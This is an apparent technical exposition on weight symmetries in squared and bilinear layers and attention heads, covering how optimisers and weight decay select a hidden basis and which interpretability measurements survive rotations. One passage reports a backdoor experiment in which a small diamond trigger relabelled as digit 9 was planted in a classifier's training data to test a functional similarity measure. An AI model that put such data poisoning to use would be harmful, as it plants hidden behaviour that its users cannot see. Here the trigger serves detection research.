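A bilinear layer with h units is therefore a squared layer with 2h neurons, in pairs with opposite output vectors. Every output is a weighted sum of the same 2h squares. Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, also write bilinear outputs as weighted sums of squares, but they use the eigenvectors of each output's interaction matrix, which generally differ between outputs.

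Bilinear units have a familiar symmetry. We can replace u by cu and v by v/c for any nonzero c, since the product does not change. To see what this does to the two squared neurons, call their weighted sums s = (p + q)/2 and t = (p − q)/2. After the rescaling they become

s' = (c + 1/c)/2 · s + (c − 1/c)/2 · t

t' = (c − 1/c)/2 · s + (c + 1/c)/2 · t.

For positive c, this is a hyperbolic rotation. At c = 2 it is the earlier example from O(1,1), which moved (3, 1) to (4.5, 3.5). In the bilinear form, the factors 4 and 2 become 8 and 1, and their product is still 8. The rest of O(1,1) comes from allowing negative c and swapping u and v.

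The rescaling works separately in each unit, whatever the readout is, if we treat the product as the nonlinear step. If we instead treat the square as the nonlinear step, the same rescaling is a symmetry only of the layer as a whole, because it mixes two neurons and works only when their output vectors are opposite. So whether a symmetry comes from the activation or from the readout can depend on how we divide the layer between them.

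Units can also mix with one another. If two units have the same output vector, their products add up, and for any number c

p1 q1 + p2 q2 = (p1 + c p2) q1 + p2 (q2 − c q1).

Written as squared neurons, the two units become four neurons, two with positive multipliers and two with negative ones. If the four weighted sums are independent, these neurons can be rotated by O(2,2), which has six dimensions. Two of those dimensions rescale the factors within a unit, and the other four mix the units. If no two units have parallel output vectors and all 2h rows of input weights are linearly independent, only the rescalings remain.

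An activation on one of the factors usually removes the rescalings as well. Gated units such as SwiGLU compute p σ(q), so rescaling u by c and v by 1/c leaves the output unchanged only if σ(q/c) = σ(q)/c for every q. ReLU satisfies this for positive c, but the smooth gate in SwiGLU does not. The gate that Abohwo and Mosen propose also fails the condition, although it is meant to stay close to the bilinear case while avoiding its unstable gradients. With the settings in their experiments, halving q from 2 to 1 lowers the gate from 0.995 to 0.66 instead of halving it.

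### Attention scores

Transformers also contain sums of products outside their MLP layers. In an attention head, which moves information between tokens, each token has a query vector and a key vector, both of them linear functions of its position in the residual stream. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query and the other's key:

q · k = q_1 k_1 + ... + q_h k_h.

As Zhao and colleagues note, we can multiply the query weights by any invertible h × h matrix M, where h is the number of query coordinates, without changing the attention scores if we also multiply the key weights by (M^T)^(-1), the inverse of M's transpose. For example, if M sends (q1, q2) to (q1 + q2, q2), the keys change from (k1, k2) to (k1, k2 − k1). With q = (3, 1) and k = (2, 1), the products q1k1 and q2k2 change from 6 and 1 to 8 and −1, but their sum, the score, is still 7.

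If a later layer could use each product separately, most of these changes would become impossible. Suppose that we mix the queries by M and the keys by M', and that a fixed matrix N gives the new products from the old ones. Row i requires

(M_i1 q_1 + ... + M_ih q_h)(M'_i1 k_1 + ... + M'_ih k_h) = N_i1 q_1 k_1 + ... + N_ih q_h k_h.

The right side has no product of q_j with k_l when j ≠ l, so M_ij M'_il must be zero whenever j ≠ l. Since neither matrix has a row of zeros, row i of M and row i of M' each have exactly one nonzero entry, in the same column. The two matrices must therefore apply the same permutation, but they can scale the entries differently. The elementwise square also allows only permutations and scalings.

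Adding more outputs to an MLP layer can remove the rotations. In plain attention, however, the query-key dot product always adds its terms with equal weights, so the individual query and key coordinates remain arbitrary however wide the model is.

The size of the symmetry group depends on which vectors we may mix. In a bilinear layer, both factors come from the same input, so a change of basis can combine them. Queries and keys come from different tokens and have to stay separate. For sums of 64 terms with equal, fixed weights, the groups compare as follows:

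| Terms | Changes that preserve the sum | Dimensions for 64 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | O(64) | 2,016 |
| Cubes | Permutations | 0 |
| Squared ReLUs | Permutations | 0 |
| Products with both factors from one input | O(64,64) | 8,128 |
| Products of queries and keys | All invertible 64 by 64 matrices | 4,096 |

Many language models reduce this freedom by applying rotary position embeddings between the weights and the dot product. These rotate fixed pairs of query and key coordinates through angles that depend on the token's position, so M must commute with the rotations. If every pair rotates at a different speed, M can only rotate and rescale each pair separately, which reduces the freedom from 4,096 dimensions to 64. The pairs are fixed, but the two axes within each pair are still arbitrary.

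## What training does with the free rotations

The training loss depends on a one-output squared layer only through its interaction matrix B, so all weights that produce the same B have the same loss. The loss alone therefore doesn't favour one hidden basis over another. Any preference must come from the starting weights, the update rule, or a penalty on the size of the weights.

Most update rules use the gradient, which lists the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Let G be the symmetric matrix of derivatives with respect to the entries of B. Then the derivatives with respect to the weights of neuron i are

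2 a_i G w_i for its input weights, and w_i^T G w_i for its output weight.

All points on a fibre share the same G, but their gradients generally differ.

### Gradient descent from a rotated start

Fix all output weights at 1. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple η of the gradient at each step, so W becomes W − 2ηWG. If we start from QW instead, where Q is orthogonal, then B and G are the same as before and the step gives

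QW − 2ηQWG = Q(W − 2ηWG).

Rotating the starting weights rotates the weights after the first step in the same way. The same holds at every later step, so the weights of the original and rotated runs always differ by that rotation, and the two networks compute the same function throughout training. An update rule with this property is called equivariant under rotations. The argument also holds for random batches of data, provided both runs use the same batches.

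If the starting weights are drawn independently from one normal distribution centred on zero, W and QW are equally likely starting points, so they lead to equally likely results. Each run ends with a particular set of neurons, but over many runs no hidden basis is more common than its rotated copies. Drawing the weights from a uniform distribution does not guarantee this. With two neurons and one input, for example, the two starting weights would be the coordinates of a point in a square, which a 45-degree rotation does not map to itself.

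The argument also fails for hyperbolic rotations. If the output weights are fixed at 1 and −1 and M belongs to O(1,1), starting from MW instead of W multiplies the gradient by the inverse of M's transpose, not by M. For the matrix with entries 5/4 and 3/4, that inverse has −3/4 in place of 3/4, so after one step the run from MW is no longer M times the run from W. With p positive and q negative output weights, gradient descent is equivariant only under O(p) × O(q), the orthogonal changes that mix neurons only with others of the same sign.

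Training the output weights breaks the equivariance even when they all start at 1. Suppose a layer computes x1^2 + x2^2, and G has zeros on its diagonal and a positive g elsewhere, so that lowering the coefficient of x1 x2 lowers the loss. For very small steps, the changes in W move the off-diagonal entries of B at the rate −4g, however the neurons are rotated at the start. The output weights do not change if the neurons compute x1 and x2, but if the neurons are turned by 45 degrees, the two output weights change in opposite directions and contribute another −g. The turned layer therefore starts to learn the x1 x2 term 25 per cent faster.

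Gradient descent has no preferred hidden basis when the output weights are fixed and equal, but this may not hold when the output weights are also trained. *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations* (2017) analyses the training of a layer with all output weights fixed at 1, so the first case applies.

### Adam works coordinate by coordinate

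Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, every weight with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by practically the same amount, regardless of the gradient's size.

For example, suppose a layer computes x1^2 + x2^2 and has to learn 4 x1^2 + x2^2, with both output weights fixed at 1. The loss is half the sum of squared errors in the entries of B. If the neurons start as x1 and x2, one Adam step of size 0.1 raises the coefficient of x1^2 from 1 to 1.21. If they start rotated by 45 degrees, the same step raises it to 1.30, because Adam changes both neurons' weights on x1 by 0.1 instead of just one. A gradient step with η = 0.01 raises the coefficient to 1.12 from either start.

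*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) examines this for models whose loss depends on two matrices U and V only through UV^T. A one-output bilinear layer with all output weights fixed at 1 is such a model, and a squared layer is the special case U = V. Adam is equivariant under permutations and sign flips, because reordering commutes with its elementwise squaring of gradients and squaring removes signs, but it is not equivariant under general rotations. For the same algebraic reason, the length-preserving intertwiners of the square are exactly the permutations, sign flips and their combinations.

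Singh proves more generally that a rule that applies a fixed function φ to each entry of the gradient is equivariant only if φ is linear. Equivariance under sign flips requires φ(−g) = −φ(g), so φ(0) = 0. Equivariance under rotation of the pair (g, 0) by an angle t then requires φ(g cos t) = cos t · φ(g) for every t, which makes φ linear. Any rule that uses only the current gradient, entrywise or not, is equivariant exactly when it multiplies the gradient by a matrix that depends on the gradient only through quantities that rotations preserve. In a squared layer, that matrix acts on the inputs, so the rule may treat some inputs differently from others but cannot single out neurons.

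Singh tested nine optimisers on recovering a 40 by 40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements to determine a general matrix of that size. Four were equivariant, including gradient descent and a version of Adam with one shared scaling factor instead of one per weight. The other five were coordinate-wise. With each optimiser at its best learning rate, every equivariant run had a smaller error than every coordinate-wise run, though the gap between the largest equivariant error (0.313) and the smallest coordinate-wise error (0.337) was narrow. Standard Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 at all five learning rates at which it fitted the data. When Singh gradually replaced Adam's separate scaling factors with the shared one, the error fell from 0.570 to 0.201.

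Equivariance alone did not determine the outcome. One equivariant rule reached an error of 0.61, worse than Adam, and a coordinate-wise rule based on signs recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its step size shrank slowly enough. But the gradual replacement changes little except the separate scaling, so it is good evidence that this scaling matters.

Singh trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function but differed by a rotation of the query and key coordinates in each attention head. Under gradient descent, the two models in each pair remained indistinguishable. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their products of query and key weights differed by 56 per cent, so the choice of hidden basis had changed what the models learned.

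### Does Adam align features with the axes?

An update rule that is not equivariant may favour some basis, but not necessarily the neuron axes. The best evidence that Adam favours them comes from the residual stream, where the architecture also leaves the basis free. Elhage and colleagues (2023) found that in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. If features pointed in random directions, each would be spread over many coordinates, and the coordinates of an activation vector would look like draws from a normal distribution.

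They measured the departure from this with kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are more common. It was far above 3 in the model's own coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the activations. They then tried to eliminate the possible causes:

- Normalisation: replacing the model's normalisation step with one that does not depend on the basis left the extreme values in place.
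- Rounding: rotating the weights of a trained model barely changed its loss, so the model did not need its original coordinates for numerical accuracy.
- Training in another basis: models that applied fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers trained as well as the original, and kurtosis in the stream was almost exactly 3.

The extreme values reappeared in the coordinates where the layers did their computations when all layers shared one rotation, but almost vanished when each layer had its own. Adam was the strongest remaining operation that depended on the basis, but Elhage and colleagues said they had not proved it caused the extreme values.

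In the forum post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus directly compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent plus momentum, which is equivariant. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with each optimizer. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. This is strong evidence for this small model, though they go further and call it conclusive. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the two runs differed in more than their treatment of coordinates. Caples and Neuhaus also leave open how Adam aligns features with the axes.

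Other experiments test whether Adam benefits from the coordinates it works in. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that rotating the whole weight vector of a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 made it train much worse with Adam. Elhage and colleagues' rotated models trained normally, but they rotated only the stream's coordinates, whereas rotating the whole weight vector mixes weights from unrelated parts of the network.

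*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) supports this reading. Rotating one type of transformer layer at a time did little harm, except for the embeddings and the value layers (which compute what attention passes between tokens). Rotating the embeddings did no noticeable harm when the rotation mixed only weights belonging to the same token. Adam also trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, well under every rotation tested. Adam can therefore single out a hidden basis without training better because of it.

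### What gradient flow conserves

With very small steps, gradient descent approaches gradient flow, in which the weights move continuously at a velocity equal to minus the gradient. *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* shows how a continuous symmetry can give a quantity that stays constant along this path. The method starts from the fact that moving along a symmetry leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient and the velocity are both perpendicular to that direction.

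Rescaling neuron i multiplies w_i by e^s and a_i by e^(−2s). For small s, the weights move in the direction (w_i, −2a_i). Writing a dot above a letter for its rate of change, perpendicularity means

w_i · ẇ_i − 2 a_i ȧ_i = 0.

The left side is half the rate of change of |w_i|^2 − 2 a_i^2, so gradient flow conserves that quantity. If it starts below zero, the output weight a_i can never reach zero, because |w_i|^2 would then have to be negative. The weight therefore keeps its sign throughout training. With several outputs, the squared length of the output vector replaces a_i^2 in the conserved quantity.

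Now fix two output weights at 1 and −1. A small hyperbolic rotation moves (w_1, w_2) in the direction (w_2, w_1), and perpendicularity gives

w_2 · ẇ_1 + w_1 · ẇ_2 = 0.

This is the rate of change of w_1 · w_2, so gradient flow conserves the dot product of the two neurons' input weights. A hyperbolic rotation with parameter t changes the dot product to

cosh(2t) w_1 · w_2 + sinh(2t) (|w_1|^2 + |w_2|^2)/2,

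which always increases with t. Each point along the hyperbolic family therefore has its own value, and the starting weights determine which point on the family training can reach. Earlier, ten hyperbolic steps turned neurons that computed x1 and x2 into two near-copies of 512(x1 + x2). The dot product of their weights rose from 0 to about 524,288, so gradient flow that starts from perpendicular neurons can never end there.

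For a circular rotation, the corresponding formula gives nothing. The small movement is (−w_2, w_1), and perpendicularity gives

w_1 · ẇ_2 − w_2 · ẇ_1 = 0.

The minus sign prevents the two terms from combining into the rate of change of w_1 · w_2. The general formula for the conserved quantity takes the dot product of the weights with the direction of movement, which here is −w_1 · w_2 + w_2 · w_1 and always equals zero. This leaves only a condition on the velocity. The two neurons' weights on each input give a point in a plane, and the condition is that the angular momenta of all these points about the origin add up to zero.

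With two or more inputs, zero total angular momentum does not fix the final orientation, just as a falling cat can turn over without any. Suppose two neurons with output weights 1 start as x1 and x2. If G is at first diagonal and training doubles the weights on x1, and G later has only off-diagonal entries, the neurons can end as

2.5 x1 + 1.5 x2 and 0.75 x1 + 1.25 x2.

With a constant G, training could instead go straight to the same function and end with approximately

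2.30 x1 + 1.23 x2 and 1.23 x1 + 1.52 x2.

These pairs differ by a rotation of 11.3 degrees, even though the angular momentum was zero throughout both routes. The final hidden basis therefore depends on the order in which the layer learns, and we could not predict it from the starting weights and the final B alone.

Real training takes finite steps, so these quantities can drift. *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* reports that the drift in two-layer linear networks is at most of the order of the squared learning rate. It also points out that common starting distributions confine the conserved quantities to a narrow range, so gradient descent reaches only a small part of each set of equivalent solutions.

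### Weight decay with fixed output weights

Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss, equal to (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights. Unlike the loss, the penalty can vary along a fibre. If the output weights are fixed at 1 and −1, the penalty adds −λw_i to each neuron's velocity. The dot product w_1 · w_2, which is constant without weight decay, then shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λτ), where τ is the training time. Weight decay therefore makes the positive and negative neurons perpendicular.

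Perpendicular neurons also have the smallest weights. For the function x1^2 − x2^2, the squared weights of the neurons computing x1 and x2 sum to 2. After the hyperbolic rotation with entries 5/4 and 3/4, the sum is 4.25, and after ten such rotations it is more than a million.

The same is true for any number of neurons. Let E be the reflection that keeps the eigenvectors of B with positive eigenvalues and reverses those with negative eigenvalues. A reflection preserves length, so w^T E w is at most |w|^2 and at least −|w|^2. Applying the upper bound to the positive neurons and the lower bound to the negative ones shows that the sum of all |w_i|^2 is at least the nuclear norm of B, which is the sum of the absolute values of its eigenvalues. When B has rank h, equality holds exactly when the positive neurons span the same space as the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, and the negative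 neurons span the same space as those with negative eigenvalues.

Weight decay removes every hyperbolic direction but leaves the circular ones, because rotating neurons of the same sign among themselves does not change the sum of their squared weights. For p positive and q negative neurons, the remaining freedom is O(p) × O(q). With 50 of each, weight decay removes 2,500 directions and leaves 2,450.

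*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) uses this invariance to simplify the analysis of squared networks. For a layer whose matrix has no negative eigenvalues, weight decay on W becomes a penalty on the matrix's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, and training becomes a problem about that matrix alone. A solution therefore does not determine which basis the neurons will have.

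### Weight decay on both layers

If the output weights also train and weight decay applies to them too, the penalty can select individual neurons. The function fixes neither |w_i| nor a_i separately, but rescaling preserves the neuron's strength, c_i = |a_i| |w_i|^2. For a given strength, |w_i|^2 + a_i^2 is smallest when |w_i|^2 = 2 a_i^2, and its value is then

(2^(1/3) + 2^(−2/3)) c_i^(2/3), or about 1.89 c_i^(2/3).

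*Neural Spectrahedra and Semidefinite Lifts* (2021) gives this scaling step with the same constant. The conserved quantity associated with rescaling is zero at the balance |w_i|^2 = 2 a_i^2, and weight decay drives it to zero in the same way as the dot product above.

It remains to find which rotation makes the sum of the c_i^(2/3) smallest. What follows is a derivation, not a quoted theorem. Suppose all output weights are positive and B has rank h. We can scale the output weights to 1 while comparing strengths. Each possible W is then an orthogonal matrix Q times one in which the neurons lie along the eigenvectors of B, and

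c_i = Q_i1^2 λ_1 + ... + Q_ih^2 λ_h,

where λ_1, ..., λ_h are the nonzero eigenvalues. The squares in each row of Q add up to 1, so every strength is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. The graph of c^(2/3) bends downwards, so the value at an average is at least the average of the values. The squares in each column also add up to 1. Adding the inequalities for all neurons therefore gives

c_1^(2/3) + ... + c_h^(2/3) ≥ λ_1^(2/3) + ... + λ_h^(2/3).

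Equality holds only if the eigenvalues that each neuron averages are all equal. If the eigenvalues are all different, the neurons must be the eigenvectors of B, up to order and sign. If some eigenvalues are equal, the neurons that share an eigenvalue can still rotate among themselves.

For B = diag(4, 1), the penalties are:

| Turn away from the eigenbasis | Strengths c_1 and c_2 | Sum of squared weights, outputs fixed at 1 | Sum of squared weights, both layers trained |
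|---|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 4 and 1 | 5 | 6.65 |
| 15 degrees | 3.80 and 1.20 | 5 | 6.74 |
| 30 degrees | 3.25 and 1.75 | 5 | 6.89 |
| 45 degrees | 2.5 and 2.5 | 5 | 6.96 |

The lower bound also holds for mixed signs and for layers with spare neurons, by a known theorem about products of matrices. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (2025) explains that penalising the squared entries of L factors is equivalent to penalising the singular values of their product, each raised to the power 2/L, and *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) states the same equivalence. The interaction matrix B = W^T diag(a) W is a product of three factors, so the power is 2/3. Multiplying both copies of W by s and dividing diag(a) by s^2, with s^6 = 1/2, gives the constant 1.89, and the eigenbasis reaches the bound.

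These arguments compare the points of one fibre, but we can also examine where training stops. At a point where the loss and the penalty balance,

2 a_i G w_i + λ w_i = 0, or G w_i = −(λ / 2a_i) w_i.

Every neuron with a nonzero output weight is then an eigenvector of G. Since G is symmetric, eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, so neurons with different output weights are perpendicular. If all the output weights differ, the neurons are also eigenvectors of B. Neurons with equal output weights can be exceptions, such as the pair at 45 degrees in the table. But the penalty there is the highest along the rotation, so a small turn in either direction lowers it.

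How close a real training run comes to the eigenbasis depends on how long it lasts, because the loss does not push the weights along the fibre and the penalty turns the neurons slowly when λ is small. *Neural Spectrahedra and Semidefinite Lifts* also proves that finding the best weights under this penalty is NP-hard in the limit of weak weight decay, so no efficient method is likely to solve every case. The hard part is finding the best function, since computing the eigenbasis of a known B is easy.

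The choice of the eigenbasis depends on penalising squares. In the same paper, penalising the cubes of |a_i| and |w_i| gives a total penalty proportional to the sum of the c_i. For positive neurons, this sum is the trace of B, so the cubic penalty leaves all their rotations free. With fourth powers, the total would be proportional to the sum of c_i^(4/3), which is convex. For B = diag(4, 1), that sum is 7.35 in the eigenbasis and 6.79 at 45 degrees, so the penalty would favour neurons that mix the eigenvectors equally.

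In a layer with several outputs, the two-layer penalty acts the same way within each group of neurons whose output vectors are parallel. When the output vectors are only almost parallel, a rotation changes the loss slightly, and a small penalty may still determine the basis.

### Minimum-norm selection in ReLU networks

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* studies how a preference for small weights selects among equivalent networks with one hidden layer. It starts from a catalogue of symmetries and minimizes the sum of squared weights and biases over all networks of a given width that those symmetries connect. Its main theorem covers activations such as ReLU, for which multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number.

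In the theorem, neurons that switch at the same hyperplane form a group. For each group, the symmetries preserve a vector β, the sum of the neurons' output vectors, each multiplied by the length of that neuron's combined vector of input weights and bias. If neurons from the groups with nonzero β can also reproduce the linear and constant parts of the function, the smallest possible sum of squares is twice the sum of the lengths of the β vectors. At this minimum, groups with β = 0 disappear. If a linear independence condition also holds, all networks at this minimum, of any sufficient width, have the same pattern of similarities between their hidden activations.

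The corresponding penalty for a single ReLU neuron is 2c, where c is now the product of the lengths of its input and output weights. Splitting it into two copies with half the output weight each, and then rebalancing their weights, leaves the total penalty unchanged. For squared neurons, the same split raises the penalty by 26 per cent because of the power 2/3, so weight decay on both layers also discourages duplicates.

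The catalogue's scalings apply only to ReLU-like activations, and it omits the rotations of squared layers. The paper does not claim that its symmetries make up the whole fibre. One of its corollaries, which covers every even activation, including the square, states that each feature of the smallest network persists, up to scale, in every network that the catalogue connects to it. Rotating a squared layer can produce a network outside that set that shares no features with the original. For B = diag(4, 1), a search that started at 45 degrees and used only the catalogue and rescaling would stop at a penalty of 6.96 and miss the minimum of 6.65.

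## What can still be read from a layer whose neurons can be rotated

A squared layer's function fixes its interaction matrices and everything we can calculate from them. Other quantities can differ between sets of weights that compute the same function, so measuring them describes only one set of weights.

We can measure an interaction matrix without seeing the weights at all. If f is a single output with interaction matrix B, then for any two inputs x and y

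x^T B y = (f(x + y) − f(x) − f(y)) / 2.

Choosing inputs that have a single 1 and are 0 elsewhere gives the entries of B one by one. Mathematicians call this step polarisation. It also constrains the hidden layer. Because B = W^T diag(a) W, the left side equals

a_1 z_1 z'_1 + ... + a_h z_h z'_h,

where z and z' are the weighted sums for the two inputs, before squaring. This weighted product is the same for every weight setting in a fibre, even though its separate terms can change.

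The function also fixes the rank of B, which determines the smallest possible number of neurons. It fixes the signature (p, q) too, where p and q are the numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues. If q is zero, the output can never be negative. If B sends some input direction to zero, moving the input in that direction never changes the output. These facts are the same for every member of the fibre, so an analyst can report them without knowing which member was produced by training.

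### Similarity and ablation

Take f = x1^2 + x2^2 with W = I and both output weights equal to 1. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the squares (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine similarity is 0. After a 45-degree turn of the neurons, both inputs give the squares (1/2, 1/2), and the similarity is 1. For a turn by an angle t, it is

sin^2(2t) / (2 − sin^2(2t)),

which takes every value between 0 and 1 as t varies. At 22.5 degrees, for example, it is 1/3.

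Before squaring, the two hidden vectors stay perpendicular at every angle, because the output weights are equal and the weighted product is then the ordinary dot product. It is therefore safe to compare this layer's hidden vectors before the square. It would not be safe if the output weights were 1 and −1. The hyperbolic rotation with entries 5/4 and 3/4 would then send the same two inputs to (5/4, 3/4) and (3/4, 5/4), raising their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.88.

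Researchers often compare hidden activations with measures that are invariant to certain transformations. Klabunde and colleagues list six groups of transformations commonly used for this, the broadest of which combines any invertible linear map with a shift. Even invariance to all of these would not cover the rotation. The 45-degree rotation gives two inputs the same squares when their squares differed before, so no invertible map takes the old squares to the new ones. This problem arises even without spare neurons. Width does matter for the ReLU networks in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, where wider networks with exactly the same function can have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity.

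Ablating a single neuron, which means deleting it to see what changes, has the same weakness. Deleting the first neuron leaves x2^2 if W = I. After the 45-degree turn it leaves (x1 + x2)^2 / 2, and after an equal turn the other way it leaves (x1 − x2)^2 / 2. At the input (1, 1), the full output is 2 and the three ablated layers give 1, 2 and 0. An experimenter who tested only this input would conclude that the first neuron supplies half, none or all of the output, depending on the rotation.

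The function does fix the total of these effects. The output is a sum over neurons, so at any input the changes from deleting each neuron separately add up to the whole output. Only the division among the neurons is arbitrary. In a layer with several outputs and a W of full row rank, neurons can rotate only within groups whose output vectors are parallel, and each group's total contribution stays the same. The function therefore determines the effect of deleting a whole group, even when the effect of deleting one member depends on the choice of rotation.

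| Quantity for f = x1^2 + x2^2 | W = I | After the 45-degree turn |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction matrix | Identity | Identity |
| Rank and signature | 2 and (2, 0) | 2 and (2, 0) |
| Weighted product for inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Squares at the input (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Cosine similarity of the squares for (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Output without the first neuron | x2^2 | (x1 + x2)^2 / 2 |

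### Comparing functions instead of activations

We can check whether two layers do the same thing by comparing their interaction matrices. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, build a similarity measure on this idea for networks made of bilinear layers and a similar kind of attention. They collect each network's coefficients in a tensor, symmetrise it to keep only the part that affects the outputs, and take the cosine between the two tensors. For a squared layer, the tensor is the stack of matrices B_k. A cosine between raw weight matrices is much less reliable. For example, rotating the neurons of the layer with W = I by 90 degrees gives a weight matrix whose cosine with the original is 0, even though the function has not changed.

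The new measure still requires a choice of how to weigh inputs. One version compares matrix entries directly, so the similarity of two one-output layers with matrices B and C is proportional to tr(BC), where tr adds up the diagonal entries. The version that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prefer averages the product of the two outputs over normally distributed inputs. For squared layers without biases, this average is

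2 tr(BC) + tr(B) tr(C).

The functions x1^2 and x2^2 have similarity 0 under the first version and 1/3 under the second. The second similarity is above 0 because both outputs are positive and tend to be large when the input is large. Rotating the hidden neurons doesn't change either similarity.

In one experiment, they trained a classifier on photographs of house numbers, then continued with a small black diamond on 10 per cent of the training images, which they relabelled as the digit 9. The classifier learned to call 96 per cent of marked images a 9, while its test accuracy on unmarked images stayed at 81 per cent. To see whether a measure could detect the change, they compared saved copies of the model from before and after. They subtracted the average similarity across the two periods from the average similarity within each period, so a larger gap means a clearer signal:

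| What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|
| Outputs on unmarked images | 0.09 |
| Raw weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Symmetrised tensors | 0.24 |
| Symmetrised tensors, output for digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on marked images | 0.62 |

Measuring the largest gap requires images with the diamond on them, so only someone who already knows the trigger can do it. All the copies were made by further training one model and probably kept much of its hidden basis, so the experiment tests a dataset's blind spots better than it tests rotations. The invariance under rotations follows from the algebra and doesn't depend on the experiment.

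### When something else reads the neurons

Researchers train a linear probe to predict some property of the input from a weighted sum of hidden activations. If the probe reads the squares in the example with W = I, it can compute x1^2 − x2^2 exactly, but no choice of weights gives x1 x2. After the 45-degree turn, it can compute x1 x2 but not x1^2 − x2^2. A probe can therefore succeed on one layer and fail on another that computes the same function.

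The probe is a second output. A probe for x1^2 − x2^2 adds the row (1, −1) to the readout, which already has the row (1, 1). The neurons' output vectors become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are not parallel, so the layer and probe together have only trivial symmetries. If we rotated the neurons, we could not adjust the probe to give the same predictions.

The same is true of any other part of a network that reads the squares in different proportions. A later layer might use z1^2 + z2^2 for one purpose and z1^2 alone for another. An analyst who considered only the first use would wrongly conclude that the neurons were arbitrary. We have to list everything that reads the layer before dismissing single-neuron measurements.

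If the network itself uses z1^2 separately, rotating the neurons changes its behaviour unless other weights can compensate. A probe that a researcher adds afterwards does not change the network's behaviour. If the probe succeeds, it shows that a property can be read as a weighted sum of the squares for this set of weights, but it gives no evidence that the network uses that property.

### Eigenvectors in place of neurons

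If the neurons are arbitrary, an analyst needs other directions to examine. Sharkey (2023) started the work that led to one way of finding them. In *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, he pointed out that a tensor with three indices describes everything a bilinear layer computes. Each output is a sum of interactions between pairs of input features, so we can study the interactions one pair at a time. In an ordinary MLP layer, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others at once.

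Sharkey's candidates included the singular vectors of the weight matrices, which are their directions of strongest response, and directions that are as statistically independent as possible on real data. He did not yet propose eigenvectors. He accepted that the choice would always be somewhat arbitrary, because linear transformations do not imply a privileged basis.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, including Sharkey, developed the eigenvector method in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*. They first choose an output direction u, such as the direction that raises the score of one digit in an image classifier. Adding the interaction matrices with the entries of u as weights gives a single symmetric matrix Q, which they split into eigenvalues λ_i and perpendicular eigenvectors v_i of length 1:

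u · f(x) = λ_1 (v_1 · x)^2 + ... + λ_d (v_d · x)^2.

Each term has the form of a squared neuron with input weights v_i and output weight λ_i. For a squared layer with one output and enough neurons, the eigenvectors therefore give one member of the fibre, the one that weight decay on both layers favours. The sum contains no products between different eigenvectors, and keeping only the terms with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value gives the best approximation to Q with that number of terms. Every hidden basis gives the same Q, so an analyst gets the same eigenvalues whichever neurons training produced.

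Pearce and colleagues tested the method on classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The digit classifier turns 784 pixels into 512 numbers, passes them through a bilinear layer with 512 units, and computes ten scores. Each digit has 512 eigenvalues, but only a small fraction are large enough to matter. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom part. For clothing, the leading eigenvectors detect particular edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

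Across five training runs, the leading eigenvectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, depending on model size. Comparing single neurons could have given a low similarity even if all five runs had learned the same function. The eigenvectors also revealed overfitting in models trained without added noise. Some were concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image, and the researchers used these to design patterns that made the classifier output a wrong digit.

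A stricter test uses a task with a known answer, in which the label depends on whether an image resembles either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. A square suits this task because it gives the same result for a strong match of either sign. The trained model had one large eigenvalue, 0.19, and the others were at most 0.04 in absolute value. The eigenvector for the large eigenvalue matched the hidden target picture, so the researchers recovered the rule from the weights without any images.

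In language models, output directions are harder to choose. Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders, models that learn to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. In a six-layer transformer trained on children's stories, they studied one direction that promotes positive words such as "good" after a negation. For this direction, two eigenvalues were dominant, 0.62 and −0.66. The two corresponding terms had a correlation of 0.66 with the direction's activation, and 0.76 on inputs where it was active. The researchers say they cherry-picked this example.

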